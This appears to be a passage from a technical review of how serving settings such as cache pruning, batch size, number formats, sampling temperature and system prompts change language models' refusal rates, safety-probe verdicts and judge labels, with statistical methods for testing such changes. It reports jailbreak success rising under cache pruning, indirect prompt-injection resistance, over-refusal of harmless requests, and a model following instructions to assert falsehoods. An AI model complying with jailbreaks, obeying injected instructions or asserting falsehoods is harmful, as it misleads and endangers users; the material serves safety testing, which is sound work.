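Some servers save memory by discarding cached tokens instead of rounding them, and that can weaken safety too. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that keeping only a quarter of the tokens raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B from 29.9% to 63.2%.

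### Safety monitors that read the model's internal state

Some developers supplement refusals with activation probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally to flag, for example, a harmful request. The live service may use a different numerical format or batch size from the one used to train the probe.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) tested whether batch size and numerical format change probes' verdicts. Khatri trained 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, then ran them at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in FP32, bfloat16 and FP16, which has three more significant bits than bfloat16. Khatri did not quantize the weights beyond those formats.

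| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | When the generated tokens matched | When they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The probes were stable, and their verdicts changed mainly because the model had begun to generate different text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the end of the prompt. A probe separates two classes that are far apart, while the model selects from many tokens, and the top candidates are often nearly tied. In FP32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

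At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but average accuracy moved by only about 0.3 percentage points because the changes went in both directions about equally. Average refusal rates hide changes in the same way.

Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages, which are easier to separate than harmful and harmless requests. A safety probe would probably face more borderline cases, so more of its verdicts would change. A developer can reasonably expect a probe that reads only the prompt to keep working when the batch size changes, but should measure the flip rate of a probe that reads the response.

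FP16 failed outright with Gemma-3-4B. The format can't hold numbers above 65,504, so the model's internal values overflowed and most of the stored results were not valid numbers. A monitor has to detect this and report a fault, because any verdict based on those results would be meaningless.

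## How do random sampling and operator settings affect the result?

Studies A to C used only greedy decoding, so they don't cover services that sample tokens at random. In small open models, random sampling seems to change safety labels considerably more often than batching does. Operators can also change the average refusal rate through settings such as the system prompt, and customers control some of those settings after release.

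### Temperature and seeds

At any temperature above 0, the software draws a random number to choose each token. In the padlock example at temperature 1, "Sorry" has a 52.5% chance, so a draw below 0.525 starts a refusal and a higher one starts an agreement. A formula generates the draws from a starting number called the seed, so reusing the seed repeats the draws and changing it produces new ones.

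Batching slightly changes the probabilities of the next token, while sampling sometimes picks a less likely token without changing the probabilities. Sampling can therefore change the response to many more prompts. For example, if "Sorry" has a 90% chance of being the first token, greedy decoding gives a refusal at practically any batch size, but with sampling at temperature 1, about one response in ten starts some other way.

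Fixing the seed doesn't remove the batch effect, because it fixes the random draw but not the word probabilities. Suppose the model starts with "Sorry" whenever the draw is below that word's probability. If the draw is 0.52 and batching lowers the probability from 52.5% to 51%, the model starts with a different word.

### How often labels change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

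At a single temperature, with only the seed changing, the share was lower:

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Seeds have no effect at temperature 0, so the first row reflects numerical differences and inconsistent judging.

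These percentages aren't comparable with the batching flip rates of 0% to 2.4%, which each compare two runs. Larsen counts a prompt if any run differs from the rest, so the share can only grow as runs are added. Larsen also reports the average share of the five runs that received the most common label, which allows a fairer comparison. For Llama, this was 98.5% at temperature 0 and 92.6% at temperature 1, which implies that two randomly chosen runs disagreed on roughly 2.5% of prompts at temperature 0 and 12% at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 1 therefore produced about five times as much disagreement as greedy decoding on the same model and prompts.

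The third label, partial compliance, accounts for some of this. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label in the 20 runs. That average falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Stability also varies by type of request. Larsen classed 89.3% of 112 copyright requests as unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, but none of the 15 self-harm requests. A tester worried about dangerous instructions should therefore not take the headline range as the risk for those requests.

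Average compliance gave little indication of the instability. It was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, even though most of the models were least stable there. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to be useful.

#### How far one run can be trusted

For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen also checked how often a single run gave the same label as the majority of five seeds. The labels matched for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Using three runs raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%.

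The single run was one of the five, which slightly inflates these results. The majority label is also a lenient standard. If a model refuses a request four times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal", and a single refusing run counts as correct even though one user in five might get the harmful answer. Larsen recommends one run per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers are reasonable for finding a prompt's usual label but far too low for finding rare failures.

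### Repeating the same prompt up to 100 times

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows stress testing from engineering, where a manufacturer runs a part repeatedly to see how often it fails. The prompts come from AIR-BENCH, a test set organized by risk categories in regulations and company policies.

A first phase calibrated the method on one small model, Gemma 3n E4B, with 100 responses per prompt at each temperature. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Repeated responses at temperature 0 are mostly alike, so the 5.5% probably comes largely from a few prompts that fail nearly every time rather than from a small risk on every prompt.

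The second phase compared four models on about 225 other prompts. Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, as an ordinary benchmark might, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. A larger test used 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In that test, some models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

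Testing with few runs makes the estimate of the average failure rate less steady, but it doesn't bias the estimate downward. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, its expected measured failure rate is 5% whether it is run once or a hundred times. Broadwater's conclusion that few runs systematically underestimate the failure rate therefore can't be right for the average.

Later data from the same project support this objection. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts at temperature 0.2, first five times each and then, separately, 150 times each:

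| | 5 runs per prompt | 150 runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B: unsafe responses | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Gemma 3n E4B: prompts that failed at least once | 84 | 290 |

The average was already accurate after five runs. What the short test missed was which prompts could fail.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

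Suppose a prompt fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 63% | 95% |
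| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 26% |

A tester needs about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs with probability *p* on each run. When *p* is 1%, that is 300 runs. If five runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After 150 clean runs, that upper limit falls to 2%.

Repeated runs can easily fail to be independent. Greedy runs in the same configuration mostly repeat one another, so a hundred of them can provide little more information than one. Reusing a seed has the same effect. On a hosted service, the provider may also change something between runs. Broadwater and Broadwater used a hosted service and have no record of the hardware, compression settings or exact model revision behind their responses.

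### More repeats or more prompts?

A test budget buys a certain number of responses, and the tester has to divide it between new prompts and repeats of old ones. Take an invented pool in which 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the true average is 5%. With 1,000 responses to spend:

| | 1,000 prompts, one run each | 100 prompts, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the average | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
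| Prompts expected to show a failure | 50 | 10 |

Testing new prompts gives a smaller error and reveals more failures than repeating the same ones. The error is smaller because prompts differ a great deal from one another, and a hundred of them may not represent the pool. New prompts reveal more failures because a repeat run can find a failure that an earlier run already found. Broadwater and Broadwater's figures are consistent with this. Their five-run test of Qwen used 28,470 responses and found 771 failing prompts. At a failure rate of 7.5%, running that many different prompts once each would have found about 2,100, if enough equally risky prompts were available.

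Adding a new prompt usually takes more work than repeating an existing one, since someone has to write it and check that it is distinct. Repeats are then the only way to learn more from the prompts available. They are also necessary when a failure on one particular prompt would be serious, and when a tester using random sampling wants to know whether the model responds differently to that prompt in two configurations. With only one run in each, the tester can't tell whether a difference comes from the configuration or from chance.

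Testers can use early results to choose which prompts to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the five-run results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail in the longer test. The 10% of prompts it ranked most likely to fail contained 25.4% of these hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size. For Qwen, choosing prompts similar in meaning to ones that had already failed did almost as well. Most of the hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low ranking isn't evidence that a prompt is safe.

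### Average failure or any failure?

A tester can report either the share of responses that fail or the share of prompts with at least one failed response. In the longer test, these were 7.5% and 27% for Qwen, calculated from the same responses.

The average failure rate across repeated samples is suited to measuring risk in ordinary use, where each person asks once. If a user can retry until the model complies, it makes more sense to count a prompt as failed when any sample fails. Larsen estimated that such a user would need a median of two attempts for the 454 prompt and model combinations, out of 3,504, that produced at least one full compliance.

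OpenAI uses both methods in its GPT-6 Astra card. For jailbreaks in which an attacker adapts over several turns, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. For indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, the card averages over queries, and Astra resists 99.79% of them. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 19% of the time. Real attempts vary in their chance of success and are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how much the two methods' results can differ for the same model.

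An any-failure score means little without the number of attempts, because adding attempts can only make it worse. More attempts also give the scorer more chances to flag a safe response by mistake. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would, over 100 runs, flag 63% of prompts that the model always answers safely at least once. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times at temperature 0.8. Depending on the scoring method, 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests had at least one "success".

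### The system prompt

A system prompt can make a model more willing to refuse, better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If a model refuses a share *H* of harmful requests and a share *F* of harmless ones, then

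$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. They measured each model's readiness to refuse as *c*, where lower values mean it refuses more readily, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones as *d′*. The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At a fixed *d′* of 2.4, roughly the average, a model with the lower *c* would refuse 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. Changes in *d′* were smaller and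 less consistent. More detailed instructions, with a default for uncertain cases, also made models refuse more readily but did not reliably improve *d′*.

The evidence is weaker for the three commercial models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests, and a human reviewer agreed with the automated labels on 69% of a sample of their responses.

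Published results from elsewhere fit the same pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without the claude.ai system prompt, and *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports the effect of a prompt designed to produce psychologically informed refusals. Applying the two formulas to their figures gives:

| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
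| Claude Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% | 4.9 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 on claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| *PsychoSafe* base model, before the prompt | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| *PsychoSafe* base model, with the prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.5 | −0.04 |

In both cases, *c* fell substantially and *d′* barely changed. The Claude rows are approximate because Anthropic counts safe redirections as well as refusals in the first column.

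The gains can be much larger in multi-turn conversations. When a simulated user steered the discussion, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of suicide and self-harm conversations without a system prompt and 90% on claude.ai. For child safety, the figures were 86% and 99%. Anthropic had revised the claude.ai prompt before release to correct faults it found in the self-harm conversations.

A system prompt can reverse a comparison between models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports that, without the claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%), but on claude.ai it did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%).

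A safety prompt can also reduce rare failures. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set 25 times each through Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a short safety prompt reduced the number of requests that produced at least one unsafe response from 57 to 6.

Customers who build on a model through its API write their own system prompts, which may omit safety instructions or undermine safety. Anthropic advises these customers to add safeguards comparable to its own. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model follows system-prompt instructions to assert falsehoods it judges to be low-harm more often than other recent Claude models do.

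A developer can test a few contrasting system prompts, though not every customer's. *RefusalBench* fixed four conditions in advance: no system prompt, a prompt that gives the model a professional role with responsibility for safety, one that vouches for the user, and one that favours refusal when in doubt.

### Chat templates, reasoning effort and context length

A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the operator supplies none, so a test labelled "no system prompt" may still include one. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 measurement of the template's effect on refusals by itself, but Broadwater and Broadwater report a related problem. Their software had accidentally added an instruction to skip reasoning to every Qwen system prompt, including the one meant to be empty. Both of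 their conditions contained the instruction, so they can still be compared, but the results don't describe the model without it. Saving the exact text that reaches the model would reveal such additions.

Many models let the customer choose how much the model reasons before answering. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists five levels for Claude Opus 5. Few measurements exist of how this setting affects refusals. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests and that extended reasoning raised the rate. The Opus 5 card doesn't isolate the effect. Its results without a system prompt combine runs with reasoning on and off, while its claude.ai results all have reasoning on, so some of the improvement credited to the system prompt may come from reasoning.

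Opus 5 also accepts up to a million tokens of input, far more than a typical safety prompt contains. The closest thing to a context-length test in its card is a comparison of single messages with conversations. Without a system prompt, 99.28% of its responses to single messages about suicide and self-harm were harmless, while it handled 69% of conversations appropriately. Besides length, the tests differed in that the simulated user applied pressure in the conversations and Anthropic graded them by another standard. Still, a high score on single messages is clearly a poor guide to long conversations, and neither result covers a harmful request at the end of a 500-page document.

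*Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals that hold for single questions can fail when several questions share one prompt, so a product that uses this format needs its own test.

### Which settings stay fixed after release

Responsibility for these settings is usually divided as follows, though arrangements differ between companies:

| Setting | On the developer's own chat service | Through the API | When a customer runs an open model |
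|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Customer | Customer |
| Chat template | Developer | Developer | Supplied with the model, but the customer can change it |
| Temperature | Developer | Customer, where the service allows it | Customer |
| Reasoning effort | Developer, or the user within limits | Customer, from the levels on offer | Customer, if the model supports it |
| Context length | Developer sets the maximum | Developer sets the maximum | Customer, up to the model's limit |

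Only the chat service comes close to having a single configuration that a developer can test in full, and that configuration changes. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published claude.ai prompt for the model, is dated 9 November and mentions models released after Opus 5. The safety results in the system card date from July and were measured with a "near-final" version of the prompt at that time, so they don't show how the model behaves with the November prompt.

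## How is a real change told apart from a scoring error or chance?

A label can differ between two configurations because the model behaved differently, because the scorer mislabelled a response, or because the label varies from run to run anyway. In Study A, the only batching study with a manual review, scoring errors outnumbered real changes by almost three to one. Testers should check the labels before running statistical tests, which count scoring errors as real changes.

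### How a scorer creates false flips

In Study A, a curly apostrophe caused five false flips, all in the unsafe direction. The software recognised phrases such as "I can't" only when they had a straight apostrophe, so it missed some refusals that used a curly one and labelled them as compliance.

In *Technical Report 138 v2*, a scoring error caused by one punctuation mark raised the count of unsafe flips from 26 to 31, while the count of safe flips stayed at 18. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 18 would occur 8.5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 26 to 18 would occur 29% of the time. The error therefore made the evidence for an unsafe trend look considerably stronger than it was.

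Correcting the software removed only the fault that someone had noticed. Kadadekar gives reworded refusals as another example of what had caused scoring errors. In the manual review, 17 of the 63 candidates were genuine flips (27%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 39%). Only one person reviewed them, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

Even an accurate scorer can produce mostly false flips, because real ones are rare. Suppose a phrase matcher mislabels 1% of responses, and batching changes the wording of 120 of every 1,000 responses, about the rate in Study B's first seven models. The other 880 responses are identical in both configurations, so they get the same label twice, even if it is wrong. Among the 120 changed pairs, about 2% will have exactly one wrong label if the errors are independent. That makes 2.4 false flips per 1,000 prompts, or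 0.24%, which is more than Study A's corrected rate of 0.16% for real flips.

### Agreement between scorers

Testers often check a scorer by comparing its labels with those of a second scorer. The simple percentage of matching labels can mislead, because two scorers that both say "refusal" nearly all the time will usually match by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

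Here *pₒ* is the share of responses on which the scorers agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the scorers agree only as often as they would by chance.

The technical report compares its phrase matcher with a judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On responses from models compressed to 8 bits, the two agreed 92.7% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.234, though this was the highest value in the report. Two scorers that each labelled 95% of responses as refusals at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so 92.7% is only slightly better. In the batch-size tests, agreement was about 67% and kappa was between 0.10 and 0.14.

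*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports that two judge models, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed on the labels for 89.9% of 11,470 responses, with a kappa of 0.873. Larsen found nearly the same raw agreement between two judges, 89.1%, but a much lower kappa of 0.62.

The kappa of 0.873 probably overstates agreement. Together with the 89.9% agreement rate, it implies chance agreement of only about 20%, but with two labels used in similar proportions, chance agreement can't be below 50%. The chance figure is so low because the calculation pools several tasks, each with its own pair of labels: refusal or compliance, truthful or untruthful, biased or unbiased. A judge never has to decide whether an AdvBench response is "truthful" or a "refusal", so the pooled kappa includes agreement that the task design guarantees.

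The judges' agreement varied by task, from 98.0% of responses on BBQ to 91.1% on AdvBench, 86.1% on jailbreaks and 73.8% on TruthfulQA. On the jailbreaks, 86.1% would mean a kappa of 0.72 if refusals and compliances were equally common, but only 0.23 if one of the two made up 90% of each judge's labels. The paper doesn't give kappa by task, so the gap between its overall kappa of 0.873 and the technical report's 0.234 can't show how much better judge models are than phrase matching.

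The choice of scorer still matters. For one compressed version of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Most disagreements between the two judges concerned harmful content with disclaimers, which Sonnet labelled more strictly. There were no human labels to show which judge was correct, and two judges can make the same errors.

### Judges that contradict themselves

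A judge model can also give different labels to the same response. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items changed between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single item.

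Setting the judge's temperature to 0 helped but didn't stop its verdicts from changing. In 690 calls across two providers and three tiers of model, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba restricted the judge to its top-scoring token. Seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how often ordinary verdicts change. But the judge is also a language model on a shared server, so the rounding effects that a batching test is meant to detect can also alter the judge's labels. Tamba adds that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so some testers can't use this partial remedy.

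In a larger experiment, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority. The median was only 4% to 6%, so a few questions caused most of the instability. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality and used small, older judges, so labels for plain refusals are probably much steadier.

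Running a judge repeatedly makes its answer more stable but not more correct. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that a judge's rankings of physics essays correlated at about 0.85 between runs but at only about 0.1 with human rankings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) likewise found that essay-scoring judges were consistent, but each was biased in its own direction.

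Safety judges have similar faults. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people labelled 6,642 responses to harmful requests that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. Jailbreak methods produced most of these responses, and some of those methods generate thousands of responses and keep any that the judge flags. This selects for the judge's mistakes, so the 22% figure doesn't estimate a judge's usual accuracy. Flip candidates are selected in a similar way, so they may also include many scoring mistakes. People read only the flagged responses, so the paper can't show how many harmful ones the judge missed.

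### Errors that differ between configurations

When the same scorer labels both configurations, its errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors in both.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction for a judge's errors. If the judge labels a share *p* of responses as compliant, the estimated true share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

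where *q₁* is the share of real compliances that the judge recognises and *q₀* is the share of real refusals that it recognises. The tester estimates both from a sample with human labels.

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of compliant responses and 98% of refusals, and measures 5.0% compliance in the original configuration. Correcting for the judge's errors gives 3.4%. A compressed version of the model refuses exactly the same requests, but its refusals are rambling, and the judge now correctly labels only 96% of them. Measured compliance rises to 6.9%. Correcting that figure with the original error rates gives 5.6%, so compliance still appears to have increased even though it hasn't changed.

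*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem when testers use one calibration for several models. The problem could also arise with quantization, because compressed models in Kadadekar's audit lost their stock refusal phrases. The human-labelled sample should therefore include responses from both configurations. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that automatically scoring more responses can't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small human-labelled sample.

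### A safer way to score pairs

A tester can prevent or detect most of these errors in five steps:

1. Compare the texts first, and give identical responses a single label.
2. Score all other pairs with one fixed version of one judge, in random order, without revealing the configuration.
3. Have two people read every pair whose labels differ, also without knowing the configuration, and report how often they agree.
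4. Have them read some or all of the pairs whose text changed but whose label did not.
5. Run the judge several times on a sample of responses to measure its consistency. *Into the Unknown* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times.

Hiding the configuration from a judge or reviewer stops them from treating a response more harshly because it came from a compressed model. An appendix to Kadadekar's batching paper describes a judge that sees only the prompt and the response. Fixing the judge model's version matters because providers update their models. A tester who scores one configuration before an update and the other after it could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the tested model.

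The fourth step looks for real flips that the scorer missed. For example, a phrase matcher would give the same label to "I cannot help with that" and "I cannot stress enough how carefully you should mix these". Reviewing only the changed labels can remove false flips but cannot find missed ones, so Study A's corrected rate of 0.16% may be too low.

With greedy decoding, if about 120 responses in 1,000 change and 16 of them change label, two people can read all of the roughly 104 changed pairs that kept their label. With random sampling, nearly every text changes, so they can read only a sample. If they find no missed flips in 300 pairs, as much as 1% of such pairs could still contain one, or about 10 per 1,000.

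### Testing whether the change is more than chance

Suppose a tester has followed these steps for 1,000 harmful prompts, each run alone and under the live service's batch conditions. The reviewed labels are:

| | Refused in service | Answered in service |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when tested alone | 880 | 12 |
| Answered when tested alone | 4 | 104 |

The refusal rate fell from 89.2% to 88.4%, a net change of 0.8 percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether a change like this could be chance. It uses only the 16 flips, because the other 984 prompts give no information about which configuration refuses more often. If the configurations were equally likely to refuse, each flip would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

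$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=12}^{16} \binom{16}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{16} \approx 0.077$$

This change isn't significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided test when the only concern is whether a model has got worse. That halves the p-value to 0.038, which is significant. The tester therefore has to choose the test before seeing the results. The two-sided test is better if extra refusals would also be a problem.

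Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. The standard error of the net change, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is 0.40 points when the tester uses the pairs and 1.41 points when the tester treats the two refusal rates as if they came from different prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that pairing removes much of the variation caused by the choice of questions, because an unusually difficult set is difficult in both configurations.

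A significant result would show that the configurations differ, but not that batch size caused the difference. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same command on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of scores still changed. Changing the serving software, the number of GPUs or the GPU type raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The overall score never moved by more than 0.15 points, and none of these changes was significant. The questions tested capability, so the rates don't carry over to refusals, but they show why a tester should also compare a configuration with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this comparison in its method as a "null test". The method it adapts also included positive controls, which are known changes that the test should detect.

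Kübler and colleagues conclude that testers should look at the direction of flips rather than their number. In their data, one 8-bit version of the model changed 8.7% of scores without losing accuracy, while compressing the attention cache to 8 bits changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Flips that cancel out may well be harmless for a general accuracy score, but on safety prompts every new harmful answer still matters, and McNemar's test would not detect a change if 40 answers became harmful and 40 became safe.

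The number of flips therefore needs its own confidence interval. For *k* flips in *n* prompts, with *r* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval works better than the simpler "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" when events are rare. With no flips, the simpler method gives an interval of zero width. In the example, the 12 flips to compliance are 1.2% of the prompts, with a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 2.1%.

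### Testing whether the change is small enough

A small test can miss a large difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two configurations behave alike. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference to treat as unimportant, and the configurations pass only if the data rule out a larger one. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the net change to lie wholly inside the margin.

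With *b* = 12 flips to compliance and *c* = 4 to refusal, the interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which gives 0.8 ± 0.66 points, or about 0.14 to 1.46. That is inside a margin of 3 points, so the new configuration passes. Without the pairing, the interval would run from −1.5 to 3.1 and the same data would fail.

The interval also excludes zero, so some decline is likely even though the two-sided McNemar test wasn't significant. The two calculations use different error rates, and with only 16 flips the interval is approximate. Someone could truthfully describe the same results as "no significant change", "a probable decline" or "equivalent within 3 points".

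A change that passes with a 3-point margin may still be unacceptable. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a 3-point fall would raise its failures from 10 per 1,000 to 40. Batching would also rarely fail the test, because the net change can't be larger than the flip rate, and the highest flip rate in Study B was 2.39%. The technical report nevertheless uses a 3-point margin, and says its batch-size comparisons pass because safety and capability flip rates differ by only 1.26 points. That compares two kinds of prompt, and doesn't test whether refusal rates are equivalent when prompts are run alone and in a batch.

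A tester should set a margin in advance, based on how many extra failures the service could tolerate. The worked example would fail with a margin of 1 point. The best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover automated refusal testing, so testers can't take a standard margin from it.

No margin on the net change is enough by itself, because opposite flips cancel out. With 40 flips in each direction, the 90% interval would be about −1.5 to 1.5 points. The model would again pass at a 3-point margin, even though it had answered 40 harmful requests that it previously refused. An average also gives a rude joke the same weight as instructions for a weapon. The tester therefore needs a separate limit on flips to compliance for the most dangerous requests, such as a rule that any confirmed flip blocks release or triggers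 an investigation, whatever the average.

### Testing many configurations at once

A release check may compare several batch sizes on several test sets. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one result below *p* = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method controls this risk. The tester sorts the *p*-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

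*Technical Report 138 v2* reports applying Holm's correction to 20 comparisons and finding one significant result, at batch size 8, with *p* = 0.0332. But that is the uncorrected value for the test statistic given. Holm's method would require the smallest of 20 values to be below 0.0025, so the result is not significant after correction.

Strong effects usually survive correction for multiple comparisons. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares compressed versions of a model on 67 tool-use tasks, without correcting its *p*-values. Between the 8-bit version and one of the 4-bit versions of an 11-billion-parameter model, 19 tasks changed from success to failure and one changed from failure to success. The exact *p* is about 0.00004, far below the first Holm threshold for the study's 14 comparisons. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing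 language models, runs every comparison and corrects for all of them, so the tester can't quietly drop inconvenient ones.

Pooling all the test sets into one McNemar test avoids the correction for multiple tests, but can hide a fault that affects only one kind of request. Kübler and colleagues also test the largest decline on any single set, adjusting for having picked the largest. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B passed the pooled test (*p* = 0.21) but failed this one (*p* = 0.014). Both tests are worth running for safety, because a change might weaken only the refusal of role-play jailbreaks.

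### How many prompts are enough?

The rule for rare failures in repeated runs also applies to flips across different prompts. If none of *n* independent prompts flips, the upper 95% limit on the flip rate is about 3/*n*, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 prompts with no flips. To rule out Study A's corrected rate of 0.16%, a tester needs about 1,900 prompts with no flips.

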